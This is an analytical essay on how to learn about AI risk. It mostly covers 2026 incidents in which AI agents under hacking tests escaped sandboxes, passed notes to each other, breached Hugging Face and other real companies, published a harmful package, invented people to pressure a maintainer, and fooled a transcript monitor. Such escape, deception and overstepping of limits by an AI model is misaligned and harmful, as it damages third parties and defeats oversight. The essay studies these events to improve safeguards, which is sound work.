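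Two strategies for dealing with risk are anticipation, which means preventing harm before it happens, and resilience, which means recovering afterwards and learning from it. *Risk and Safety*, by Wildavsky and Wildavsky, explains that anticipation works only if people know what the harm will be, how probable it is and what would prevent it. Resilience requires much less foresight, but it needs general resources such as knowledge, wealth and organisation.

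The argument applies well to a lot of AI research. A company that refused to create misaligned models in the laboratory would know less about how to prevent them elsewhere.

But resilience requires someone to be left who can recover, as Wildavsky knew. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) consider a world so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause catastrophe, and say that people there need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. According to the publisher's description of his later book *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky likewise agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, though he usually preferred resilience. His letter also recommends variety. He would have wanted to limit nuclear power if it had looked likely to dominate the energy industry, since a country with several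 energy sources can cope when one fails. The same reasoning counts against letting one company's AI model run the hospitals, the banks and the power grid at the same time.

Three Mile Island was a fairly good example of an error that people could learn from. According to Morone and Woodhouse, it exposed poor management and mistakes in maintenance, operation and design, while the average resident within fifty miles received less than 1% of a normal year's background radiation. They studied how American regulators handled five kinds of hazard, expecting a mess, but found a surprisingly intelligent process. Regulators often limited the possible damage first, sometimes assumed the worst, and tested actively instead of waiting for accidents. Genetic engineers, for example, ran thousands of experiments without a known health problem before moving their work from the laboratory into the environment.

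Morone and Woodhouse admit that luck might explain part of this record, or that some harm had not yet appeared. They were also writing about only one country. In another country, India, a leak from Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal killed several thousand people in 1984. Still, their evidence weakens the idea that people must choose between blind trial and error and doing nothing.

### Learning anything and learning enough

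Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, makes the most direct reply to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try. He rejects the separate claim that they can learn nothing beforehand, and says Yudkowsky often blurs the two. He notes that researchers already have small models of alignment failures to study, and standards for interpretability that they can't yet meet. He expects developers to keep training their systems as abilities gradually increase, so that no method has to work across one huge jump from weak to strong. He also thinks they can study deception in advance. A commenter on the 2026 post quotes Sam Marks as saying that models may try to deceive people before they are good at it.

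Christiano also concedes that "reality won't 'force us' to solve alignment until it's too late". People usually fix technical problems because the failures are impossible to ignore, but a company can probably build a valuable AI product without solving alignment. For example, a misaligned model that writes excellent code may sell very well. Christiano thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific one less.

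Yudkowsky's defenders say he never claimed people would learn nothing. *AGI Ruin* says that people can gather information from weaker systems whose failures they would survive. The question is whether they will learn enough. One defender compares the dispute to asking whether a painter will sell enough pictures to pay the rent, and being told that selling pictures brings in money. The distinction seems logically right, but both sides still need to estimate how much knowledge carries over from weaker systems to stronger ones. Another commenter complains that the 2026 post offers no argument that would pin this down, and Christiano's essay doesn't offer one either.

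The more ways a system can go fatally wrong, the less likely developers are to catch them all. Suppose that a powerful system could go fatally wrong in 20 ways, and that developers have a 90% chance of finding and fixing each one while testing weaker systems. The chance that they fix all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. At 99% per flaw, it is about 82%. Developers have to catch every fatal flaw, whereas a hospital running twenty probes to find a good reporting scheme needs only one to succeed. The calculation is too pessimistic if the flaws share causes, since one fix might then remove several, or if people can still correct some of them after launch.

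OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment rests on an argument close to Christiano's. The company releases a series of models to the public so that it and everybody else can learn from each before a stronger one arrives. In a 2025 statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI describes artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the work people do, as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. The company reasons that if progress came in sudden leaps, it would make sense to treat present models with more caution than their abilities seem to call for, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019, but that if progress is continuous, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one.

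Releasing a model to real users provides evidence that laboratory tests cannot. But a company that earns money from releases has an obvious incentive to justify them this way, and the argument holds only if the company learns about problems in time to act on them. If a harm takes a year to become visible and the company releases a stronger model every few months, the company will discover the harm only after it has replaced the model that caused it.

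### How much does a clean record prove?

Statisticians can at least put a figure on what people learn from a trial in which nothing goes wrong. If a system fails at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that testers can't reject at the usual 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

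because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the "rule of three" behind the earlier finding that 1,000 harmless tasks leave room for a rate of up to 3 in 1,000.

The acceptable failure rate depends on the harm. Wildavsky and Wildavsky report that the US Environmental Protection Agency sets a threshold of one additional death in a million from a lifetime of exposure to a pollutant. They trace the figure to the Food and Drug Administration's search for a number that was essentially zero. To show with 95% confidence that an AI system's failure rate is below one in a million, testers need about three million trials without a failure. If each trial takes an hour, one copy of the system would need about 340 years. Running 1,000 copies in parallel would cut that to about four months, which makes the experiment practical for short tasks.

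The trials also have to represent real use. Suppose they cover 99.9% of the situations the system will meet. Three million trials without a failure then show that it rarely fails in those situations, but they provide no evidence about the other 0.1%. If it always fails in that 0.1%, its overall failure rate is about one in a thousand, a thousand times the bound the testers thought they had established.

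Physicists who worry that an accelerator might destroy the planet can look for evidence in collisions that occur naturally. Bostrom notes that cosmic rays already collide at far higher energy densities than accelerators produce, though he adds that other factors may matter too. AI developers have no such natural evidence about powerful AI systems.

### Four experiments against the five conditions

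The table grades four kinds of AI experiment against the five conditions. These grades are judgements, and someone who knows more about a particular model could revise them.

| Experiment | Limited loss | Visible result | Time to stop | Someone able to stop it | Like the real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse test on a small model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weakly |
| Staged release | Usually | Partly | Usually | Yes, while the developer hosts the model | Well, for the next stage |
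| Long-running autonomous agent | Only if limits on its access hold | Often late | Doubtful | Usually | Well, for the same job |
| Open-weight release | Only if the model can't do great harm | Partly | No | No | Fully |

In a misuse test, testers try to get the model to help with something harmful, such as making a poison. With a small model in a laboratory, little can go wrong if the testers are careful about what they publish. Bostrom describes Australian researchers who modified a mousepox virus while trying to develop a contraceptive for pest control. The new virus killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. It doesn't affect people, but the researchers quickly published the work, and nobody can withdraw a published method.

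Such a test may provide little evidence about a larger model. The rule of three is also misleading, because attackers don't choose their prompts at random. If 3,000 attempts fail and one unusual prompt works, attackers will share it.

A staged release gives the model to a few users first and more later. If the first *n* users have no serious incident, the rate is probably below 3/*n* per user, so the next *m* users could still suffer up to 3*m*/*n* incidents. If the next stage is ten times as large, there could be up to 30 incidents, whether the developer is going from 100 users to 1,000 or from one million to ten million. If the next stage is the same size, there could be up to 3. When people can repair the harm, a developer can use this estimate to choose the size of each stage.

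The same formula allows only small expansions when the harm would be irreversible. If a developer wants to expect no more than 0.01 such incidents in the next stage, *m* must be less than *n*/300. A million users without an incident would justify adding about 3,300 more. Experience with earlier stages therefore can't justify a large release if one failure would be ruinous. The developer needs an independent reason to think the loss is limited, such as good evidence that the model lacks the ability to cause ruinous harm.

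Long-running agents are harder to test because each trial takes longer. Three million month-long trials would take 250,000 years of agent time. A developer could run them in parallel, but three million agents working for a month would effectively be a deployment. An agent that acts once a second also takes 3,600 actions between hourly checks. The best remedy is probably to let the agent take easily reversed actions, such as drafting an order, but require approval before it sends money or deletes records. Even this becomes less effective if the approver gets 200 requests a day and stops reading them.

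Limiting an agent's access does more to make an experiment safe than predicting its behaviour. Taleb and colleagues observe that analysts can often tell whether harm could spread by examining how a system connects to everything else, without knowing what harm it will do. The pharmacy can apply this to its agent by listing the accounts it can log in to, the people it can write to, and whether it can change its own permissions or start copies of itself. Safety then depends on those limits working, and such limits failed in several tests in 2026.

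In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, so anyone can download and run the model or retrain it, including to remove its refusals. If a serious flaw appears, the developer can't delete other people's copies. It learns about real use only by giving up control over that use, and it can't see most of what people do with the model.

Nobody can undo an open release, but the damage is limited if the model can't do much harm, so not every open release is reckless. Open models also spread knowledge and make users less dependent on a few companies, which are benefits that Wildavsky would recognise. For example, outside researchers were free to retrain open models, and used them to show that training on bad advice in a narrow area can make a model broadly misaligned.

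A developer can carry out part of the experiment before it publishes the weights. It can host the model for some months and watch how people use it, while its own testers retrain a copy to remove the safeguards, as some downloaders will. It should then base its release decision on what that copy can do. These tests still don't cover the better retraining methods and tools that people may have two years later, when the same weights will still be in circulation.

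## What did the AI tests that went wrong in 2026 show?

In 2026, two AI companies and a government institute lost control of models they were testing or training when the models acted on other people's computers. This was unintended, whereas a developer that publishes a model's weights knows it is giving up control.

Most of the cases began as tests of hacking ability. A developer wants to know how much damage a criminal could do with a new model, so it tells the model to break into practice targets and turns off the filters that normally block such requests. The test is informative only if the model tries hard, and for it to be safe to fail, the model must be unable to harm anything except the practice targets.

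### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share models and data. The agents were being tested in a sandbox, a computing environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that they got out and looked for material to help them pass the test. Between July 11 and 13, they took over parts of Hugging Face's production systems, reached some internal data and copied four private code repositories. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the investigation said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

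The trouble had started in May, when an agent whose task depended on files it couldn't reach kept looking for a way round the restriction. Others began leaving each other notes in an internal service that supplied them with software, and by May 26 some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around then. On June 27 a security monitor raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. A week later the software service stopped working because the agents had overloaded it. Responders then found that the agents had gained administrator control of the service, so the responders took it offline, fixed the flaw and restarted the tests on July 7. On July 8, agents reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw.

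OpenAI's staff seem to have treated the July 5 failure as what Cynefin calls a complicated problem, a software fault that experts could find and repair, though OpenAI did not describe it that way. They repaired the fault competently, but the habits of sharing notes and looking for a way out were spread across many agents and survived the repair. Some of the agents that found the new way of passing notes ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the old notes and the internet connection were available. The leaders of incident response did not yet know about the notes or understand why they mattered.

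Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did and announced it on July 16. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On July 19, an alert that seemed unrelated led OpenAI's staff to stolen credentials. When they contacted Hugging Face about them on July 20, they learned that it had already replaced two. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

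Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Outsiders have examined these failures least. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to analyse only the events of July 7 to 13. Their 91-page analysis therefore concentrates on how the agents worked together and leaves out the June 27 decision to let the run continue.

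### Anthropic looks through its own records

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its test runs for similar behaviour. It stopped all its hacking tests the same day and had found three incidents by the next day. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), an outside partner had built the test environments, and the model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner had left the internet connection open.

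In the first case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the last case, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The earliest incident happened in April. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic initially reached had noticed anything.

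On July 30 Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and took some comfort that its newest model had stopped by itself. In a later assessment, it withdrew much of this. Researchers restarted this research model from various points in its record, and in most of the reruns it went on attacking, so they now think its stopping "may have been a lucky outcome". Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When the researchers edited the record to make this less believable, the model admitted more often that it might do real harm, but mostly carried on. It stopped only when they gave it unmistakable evidence that the internet was real.

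A single run of the research model suggested that newer models behave better, but a few more runs from the same starting point showed that this one run was weak evidence. Engineers can repeat a situation in this way, which hospital managers can't do.

The assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had left out a set of transcripts and so missed the incident. Anthropic found those transcripts only in August, while collecting material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

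### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, used a different kind of boundary. It deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools, and relied on them to attack only a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

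Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs, which is still compatible with a rate as high as 7%. These figures are also uncertain because some agents left instructions online that later agents found and used, so the runs did not all start under the same conditions.

On July 28, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its systems and stopped every run within an hour. AISI admits that the alarm came from general monitoring rather than anything built to watch the test. It had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker and did not reconsider soon enough. This failure is a small example of the collapse that Kurtz and Snowden warn about in the clear domain.

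### Another escape in September

On September 20, after OpenAI had spent August strengthening its research systems, a research model in a restricted training environment found a configuration mistake and gained limited internet access. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). That is five times the limit in a rule described in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, under which the company halts a flagged process unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

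OpenAI was reviewing its models' past activity, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Agents collecting data from US federal websites went beyond their tasks, according to The Insider's Russian-language article *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*. The Geek's *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения*, also in Russian, says that models in training and testing reached the sites of Australian government agencies too, and that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised and conceded that the company had responded badly.

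The table lists the best-documented incidents in the order in which they happened.

| Incident | Intended boundary | Known harm | Time until found | Made public | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January | Simulation without internet | Break-ins at outside organisations | About seven months | After August 31 | Searched far more transcripts |
| Anthropic, three cases from April on | Simulation without internet | Three organisations breached; harmful package ran on 15 systems | Up to three months | Six days after discovery | Stopped all hacking tests |
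| OpenAI, July 11–13 | Sandbox without internet | Parts of Hugging Face's systems breached; four private repositories copied | Seven to nine days | One day after discovery | Stopped the test, then the model |
| AISI, July 25–28 | Internet allowed, targets simulated | Attempts to deceive real people; no resulting harm found | Three days | Seven days after discovery | Stopped every run within an hour |
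| OpenAI, September 20 | Restricted training environment | Limited internet access | 15 minutes | Within a week | Automatic shutdown failed |

The time until discovery falls from seven months to 15 minutes. Some of that drop reflects rapid learning, because by September OpenAI had a monitor watching the run itself. But the comparison also favours recent incidents, because a table made in 2026 can't include autumn incidents that take many months to discover. If another incident happened in September and takes seven months to find, nobody will know about it until April 2027.

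### What the pauses did

When a test has reached real companies and nobody yet knows how, it makes sense to follow Cynefin's rule for chaos, which is to act first, then sense, then respond. The companies running the tests did roughly this several times by pausing, and the pauses differed mainly in the companies' reasons for resuming.

OpenAI's first stop, from July 5 to 7, ended when staff had closed the hole they knew about. The agents were out again on the third day.

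The next one was much broader. On July 20 OpenAI blocked the hacking test and at first cut off all outbound network access from the research environment. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the model that had done most of the damage. Four days later it found and shut down one more version from the same family, so even a company determined to stop a model can take over a week to find every copy. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, on the models it intended to release. During the two-week pause, staff strengthened the research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses and expanded monitoring. The largest planned run stayed on hold until smaller ones had produced "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Trying small runs first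 is close to probing, and suits a situation that is no longer chaotic. It is harder to say how much evidence would be enough, and outsiders can't check whether a standard of "more" has been met.

Anthropic was the second of the leading laboratories to disclose a pause in training (Nolan, 2026, in Fortune). According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused outside partners' hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Before restarting, it built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still awaited human review.

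The September pause lasted 11 days. This time OpenAI set teams of its own agents to break out of the strengthened environments. They escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through flaws that OpenAI then had to fix. Training resumed on October 1 in what OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls an offline world. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. That was a better reason to resume than the repair of a single hole, because the agents had attacked the whole boundary. The wording still allows for difficult routes and for easy ones that monitors would notice, and the failed shutdown had just shown that noticing is not enough.

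In their crisis checklist, Snowden and Rancati advise leaders to decide at the start what will trigger a return to normal. Anthropic did something like that in April, when it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could vet them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using for problems like broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and those environments could return to training only if they passed a new review. For the period after July, Anthropic's account mostly lists what was in place when it restarted the tests, which is useful but makes it hard to tell what would have kept them closed.

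### Survivable failures or lucky ones?

On one reading, these incidents show learning from experiment working as it should. Nobody is known to have died, the organisations involved are still operating, and each disclosure helped someone else. Anthropic would probably not have searched its records in July if OpenAI had disclosed nothing. Anthropic's partners now have to check that a test can be solved, that the sandbox is sealed, and that the instructions forbid internet access rather than just say there is none.

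An Anthropic experiment also made flawed training a plausible part of the explanation. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating, then tested it with another language model simulating the response to everything it did. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies. Neither the same model before this training nor the released models Anthropic tested had done anything as bad. The experiment was a safe-to-fail probe, because the model couldn't touch a real system. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

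The other reading focuses on what limited the harm. At AISI, a maintainer distrusted a stranger's code, and the institute says the margin was sometimes narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". The public registry's own security systems removed Mythos 5's package. The research model stopped in the run that happened to count, and would probably have continued in another. In every case the agents were trying to get the answer to a test, and a model with a more ambitious aim and the same access could have done much more harm. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic's later tests partly support the complaint. A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's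 written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated, though the company's new real-time monitors catch the behaviour reliably.

Anthropic believes that isolating the environments as intended would have prevented its incidents. That may be true, but OpenAI's agents twice got out of environments that the company had tried to isolate.

Both readings fit the facts, but the second better describes how the tests were designed up to July. An experiment is safe to fail only if someone designed it that way, and surviving a failed experiment doesn't by itself show that anyone did. Opus 4.7 deleted records from a real company's system, and no one had planned for that or put a limit on it. The events of September were more mixed, because the monitor worked as designed but the shutdown didn't.

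### Evidence that would settle it

Several kinds of evidence would help determine whether the companies have since built a boundary or are still relying on luck, and most would be fairly easy to gather.

A company could test its searches by planting known incidents in its records. If it planted 60 and the search found them all, the rule of three would put the share it misses below 5%, with 95% confidence. Some of the planted incidents would need to include a model arguing persuasively that nothing is real, since such an argument fooled Anthropic's monitor.

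It could also hold unannounced shutdown drills and publish the slowest times, because the average could be ten minutes even if one drill in twenty took two and a half hours.

The number of undiscovered flaws is harder to measure, but two teams that search separately can estimate it. Suppose that a company's own team finds 12 flaws and an outside team finds 10, of which 6 are the same. The outside team found half of the company's 12, so its 10 are probably about half of the total, which would be

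12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together the two teams have found 16 flaws, so about 4 remain. If both teams use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the real number will be higher. OpenAI already has some of the data for this estimate. METR and Redwood reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

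Finally, researchers could use simulated systems to rerun every recorded incident many times from shortly before the harm, and count how many runs end worse than the real one. If few do, the outcome was typical, which considerably strengthens the first reading, and if many do, people were lucky. But Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions in such replicas only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Nobody yet knows how often they would take such actions after wrongly stating that a real environment was simulated. METR may be able to narrow this down, because its agreement with Anthropic gives it transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it.

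## How can strategy adapt when waiting for evidence is dangerous?

OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their controls in 2026, after their models had attacked other people's computers. In 1980, David Collingridge, who studied how societies try to control technology, explained why people so often act only after the harm. They can easily change a technology while it is new, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. They learn about the effects once it is in wide use, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma, or the dilemma of control.

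A hospital that lets an AI agent order its drugs can face the dilemma even if no one makes an obvious mistake. In the first month, the pharmacists can switch the agent off and return to ordering by hand the same afternoon. Three years later, the two people who knew all the suppliers have retired, and managers have cut the drug stock from 14 days' supply to four because the agent is so reliable. The hospital now knows much more about its faults, but would need months to stop relying on the agent.

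In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) complain that people often cite the dilemma without engaging with the rest of Collingridge's work, which includes ways around it. He recommended keeping options open, making a technology's performance less sensitive to error, and managing entrenchment, the process by which people come to depend on the technology. For example, the hospital could have its pharmacists place one week's orders by hand every quarter. This would be a small nuisance every year and would help only if the hospital needed to switch the agent off.

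Shen (2026), in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, argues that AI makes the dilemma worse because developers release new versions quickly, nobody can see how the models reach their answers, the same model spreads across many sectors, and one failure can set off others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recommends considering what people know separately from what they can control. It lists three kinds of risk that have been harder to manage: those with newly discovered causes, those that depend on how people and politicians respond, and those from technologies with broad and poorly defined capabilities. General-purpose AI fits at least the last two.

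### A case for early action from complexity

Cynefin advises probing before committing in the complex domain. In *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) draw on much the same science but give nearly the opposite advice. They find five properties of complex systems in AI: nonlinear growth, abilities that emerge unpredictably, feedback loops, cascades, and susceptibility to catastrophic failure.

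Kolt and colleagues worry most about systems that are connected by feedback or that share a component. An algorithm that predicts house prices, for example, can influence what sellers ask, and so change the prices it later learns from. A power cut can bring down internet connections, which causes further power cuts. To see why a shared component matters, suppose that 1,000 hospitals each use a different AI model, and each model has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. About ten hospitals will have trouble, and the others can lend them staff. If all 1,000 use the same model, the expected number is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that every hospital has trouble at once and none can help the others.

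Their evidence for nonlinear growth is weaker, because much of it concerns inputs. The computing power used to train models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, but the harm models cause may not grow at that rate, or at all. Their evidence that people forecast abilities badly is better. In late 2024 OpenAI's o3 model solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, while earlier models had solved 2%. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to resist AI for at least several years.

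The first of Kolt and colleagues' three recommendations is that policymakers should be able to intervene early and at scale. Closing a border helps a great deal before a disease has spread but very little afterwards, so a strong measure can become less useful as the evidence for it grows. The measure also has to reach all the relevant people or firms. If thousands of firms use a stock-trading tool with a dangerous flaw, human inspectors can't check each one, so Kolt and colleagues think regulators may need automated oversight despite its shortcomings. They warn, however, that using AI models to check other AI models could create new feedback loops.

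Kolt and colleagues also want adaptive governance, an idea from environmental policy in which institutions revise their rules as they learn but keep the same broad aims. The European Union's AI Act allows officials to amend some provisions without reopening the whole law, but it is unclear what information would lead them to add a system to the high-risk list. Kolt and colleagues don't think this is necessarily a defect, since no list of triggers can anticipate everything. They are more critical of the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm, because the cascades they worry about are difficult to foresee.

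Regulators may need to act on incomplete evidence. If testers red-teaming a model (attacking it to find its weaknesses) have already found a dangerous ability, regulators may need to tighten the safety standard before the final results arrive. Those who profit from delay can also exploit a policy of waiting. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes how the tobacco industry around 1965 and the fossil fuel industry around 1985 used calls for better evidence to put off regulation. The paper argues that regulators should make finding evidence their first aim. It proposes 15 goals for doing so and concludes that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could all do substantially more.

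### What Covid-19 adds to the argument

Kolt and colleagues take much of their reasoning about timing from an earlier article about the pandemic, Malcai and Shur-Ofry's *Using Complexity to Calibrate Legal Response to Covid-19* (2021). Britain had 13 confirmed cases on February 24, 2020, 677 on March 9 and 12,647 on March 23. Cases grew proportionally faster in the first fortnight (52-fold) than in the second (19-fold), although increased testing may account for some of the early rise. Malcai and Shur-Ofry describe the spread in February as relatively slow, but the curve looked flat then because the numbers were small.

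Courts usually ask whether a restriction is proportionate to the harm it prevents, and whether a milder one would do. Malcai and Shur-Ofry propose that when a harm grows exponentially, a strict measure may be proportionate while the harm is least visible and hard to defend once it is obvious. They approve of New Zealand's decision to close its border and lock down before anyone there had died of Covid-19. They doubt that Israel's second border closure, imposed when the country already had tens of thousands of active cases, would count as proportionate.

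Milder measures can also be much worse than they seem. Suppose that each infected person infects three others. A measure that prevents 40% of infections lowers that number to 1.8, so one case leads to about 357 new infections in the tenth round. A measure that prevents 70% lowers it to 0.9, and the outbreak dies out. Regulators who start gently and escalate may therefore impose several measures that fail before they reach one that works. Malcai and Shur-Ofry compare Greece, which imposed very strict measures within two weeks, with Spain, which took four weeks to escalate to a full lockdown and had far more cases. They acknowledge that other differences between the countries may explain part of the gap.

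They also argue that more data might not help, because pandemics are fat-tailed: rare events are so large that typical ones are a poor guide to the average. For example, suppose the smallest possible loss is 1 and the chance of a loss greater than *x* is *x*^(−1.1). Half of all losses are then below 1.9, but the average is 11, and about 93% of losses are smaller than the average. An official who had seen a dozen ordinary incidents could easily conclude that the problem was minor.

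The comparison with AI is limited because epidemiologists knew from earlier diseases that infections multiply, whereas nobody has a comparable record for harm from AI. Some AI harms could multiply, such as software that copies itself between computers. Others, such as bad advice to individual patients, grow roughly in proportion to the number of users. Malcai and Shur-Ofry suggest reserving their test for risks that multiply, threaten a whole system and spread quickly.

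### When does acting early pay?

The precautionary principle supports intervening before harm has fully appeared or the risk is proven. Regulators use it in environmental and health policy, and Taleb and colleagues defend a narrow form of it. Critics object that it sacrifices too many benefits of new technology and fails a cost-benefit analysis. Kolt and colleagues reply that cost-benefit analysis sometimes supports precaution, because the harm from waiting is often multiplicative, growing by a factor in each period, while the losses from acting early are often additive.

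Suppose a regulator is considering an action that costs 20 and would prevent a harm entirely. The harm starts at 1 and grows for eight months, either doubling or increasing by 1 each month.

| Month | Harm if it doubles | Harm if it adds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 5 |
| 6 | 64 | 7 |
| 8 | 256 | 9 |

If the harm doubles but the regulator isn't sure that the danger is real, acting pays when the probability *p* satisfies

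256*p* > 20, or *p* > 20/256 ≈ 7.8%.

If the harm grows by 1 a month, acting is never worthwhile, even if the danger is certain, because the harm of 9 is less than the 20 spent on acting. After one month the harm is 2 in both columns, so the regulator can't yet tell which pattern applies, but it doesn't have to know. If the danger is real and there is only a 5% chance that the harm doubles each month, the expected harm is 0.05 × 256 + 0.95 × 9 ≈ 21, which still just justifies spending 20.

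The 7.8% threshold assumes that the regulator must act now or never, which is seldom true. Suppose she can wait three months, learn for certain whether the danger is real, and still stop it for 20. By waiting, she loses nothing if the danger is imaginary and 8 + 20 = 28 if it is real, so she should act at once only if *p* is above 20/28, or about 71%. If the evidence takes five months, the threshold is 20/52, or about 38%. It falls to 7.8% only if the evidence comes too late for action to help.

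Much of the disagreement between Kolt and colleagues and Cynefin's advice to probe first stems from these delays. Probing first makes sense when people can learn from it within a few doublings and still stop the harm. A regulator who would learn the truth only after the damage was done gains nothing by waiting. Some early actions are also probes. For example, a temporary limit on how many customers may use a new agent restrains the harm while people find out how fast it grows.

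The harm may also stop growing by itself. If it doubled four times and levelled off at 16 because no vulnerable systems were left, spending 20 would be a mistake. The early figures would look the same whether the growth was going to continue or stop.

Acting on warnings can be worthwhile even when most of them are false. If a regulator acts on ten separate warnings, each with a 10% chance of being real, she spends 200 and prevents an average of 256 in harm, even though about nine of the warnings will probably be false. But people comply less carefully after several pointless orders. If poor compliance made her actions only 70% effective, she would prevent about 179 and would have done better to do nothing. Compliance with later orders therefore depends on how she handled earlier warnings, and it probably helps to tell people at the start that most warnings will come to nothing.

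Delayed benefits are the most serious omission. Suppose that a new diagnostic tool will spread until it saves 40 lives a month. Postponing its release by one month loses few lives at first, because hardly anyone would have used it yet. But the whole spread then happens a month late, and by the time it is complete the delay has lost 40 lives, a full month at the final rate. So the loss from acting early can depend on how large the benefit eventually becomes, just as the loss from waiting depends on how large the harm becomes. Kolt and colleagues' example of an early action with a small burden is requiring extra guardrails after interim test results, and they are probably right that the burden in that case is additive. Their claim would be weaker for a long pause.

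### Commitments made before the evidence

Developers and regulators can avoid arguing about incomplete evidence during an emergency by deciding how to respond beforehand. They can set a capability threshold, an ability that would be dangerous, such as finding and exploiting flaws in well-defended computer systems, and commit to particular safeguards before anyone trains or releases a model that reaches it.

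In *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi*, the GW Regulatory Studies Center distinguishes failures of detection, in which nobody with authority notices a danger, from failures of action, in which people know about the danger but respond late or weakly. Commitments to act at a set threshold address only failures of action, so the threshold has to allow for what testers miss and for how long the safeguards take to build.

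Suppose that a model would be dangerous if it could do 40 hours of skilled hacking work by itself, that this ability doubles every four months, and that safeguards take eight months to build. The ability doubles twice in that time, so the developer has to start building them when the model can do 10 hours of such work. If testers typically draw out only half of a model's ability, because others will find better prompts, the developer should start when tests measure 5 hours. A developer that waited for a measurement of 40 hours would start when the model was already dangerous. The lower threshold will cause more false alarms.

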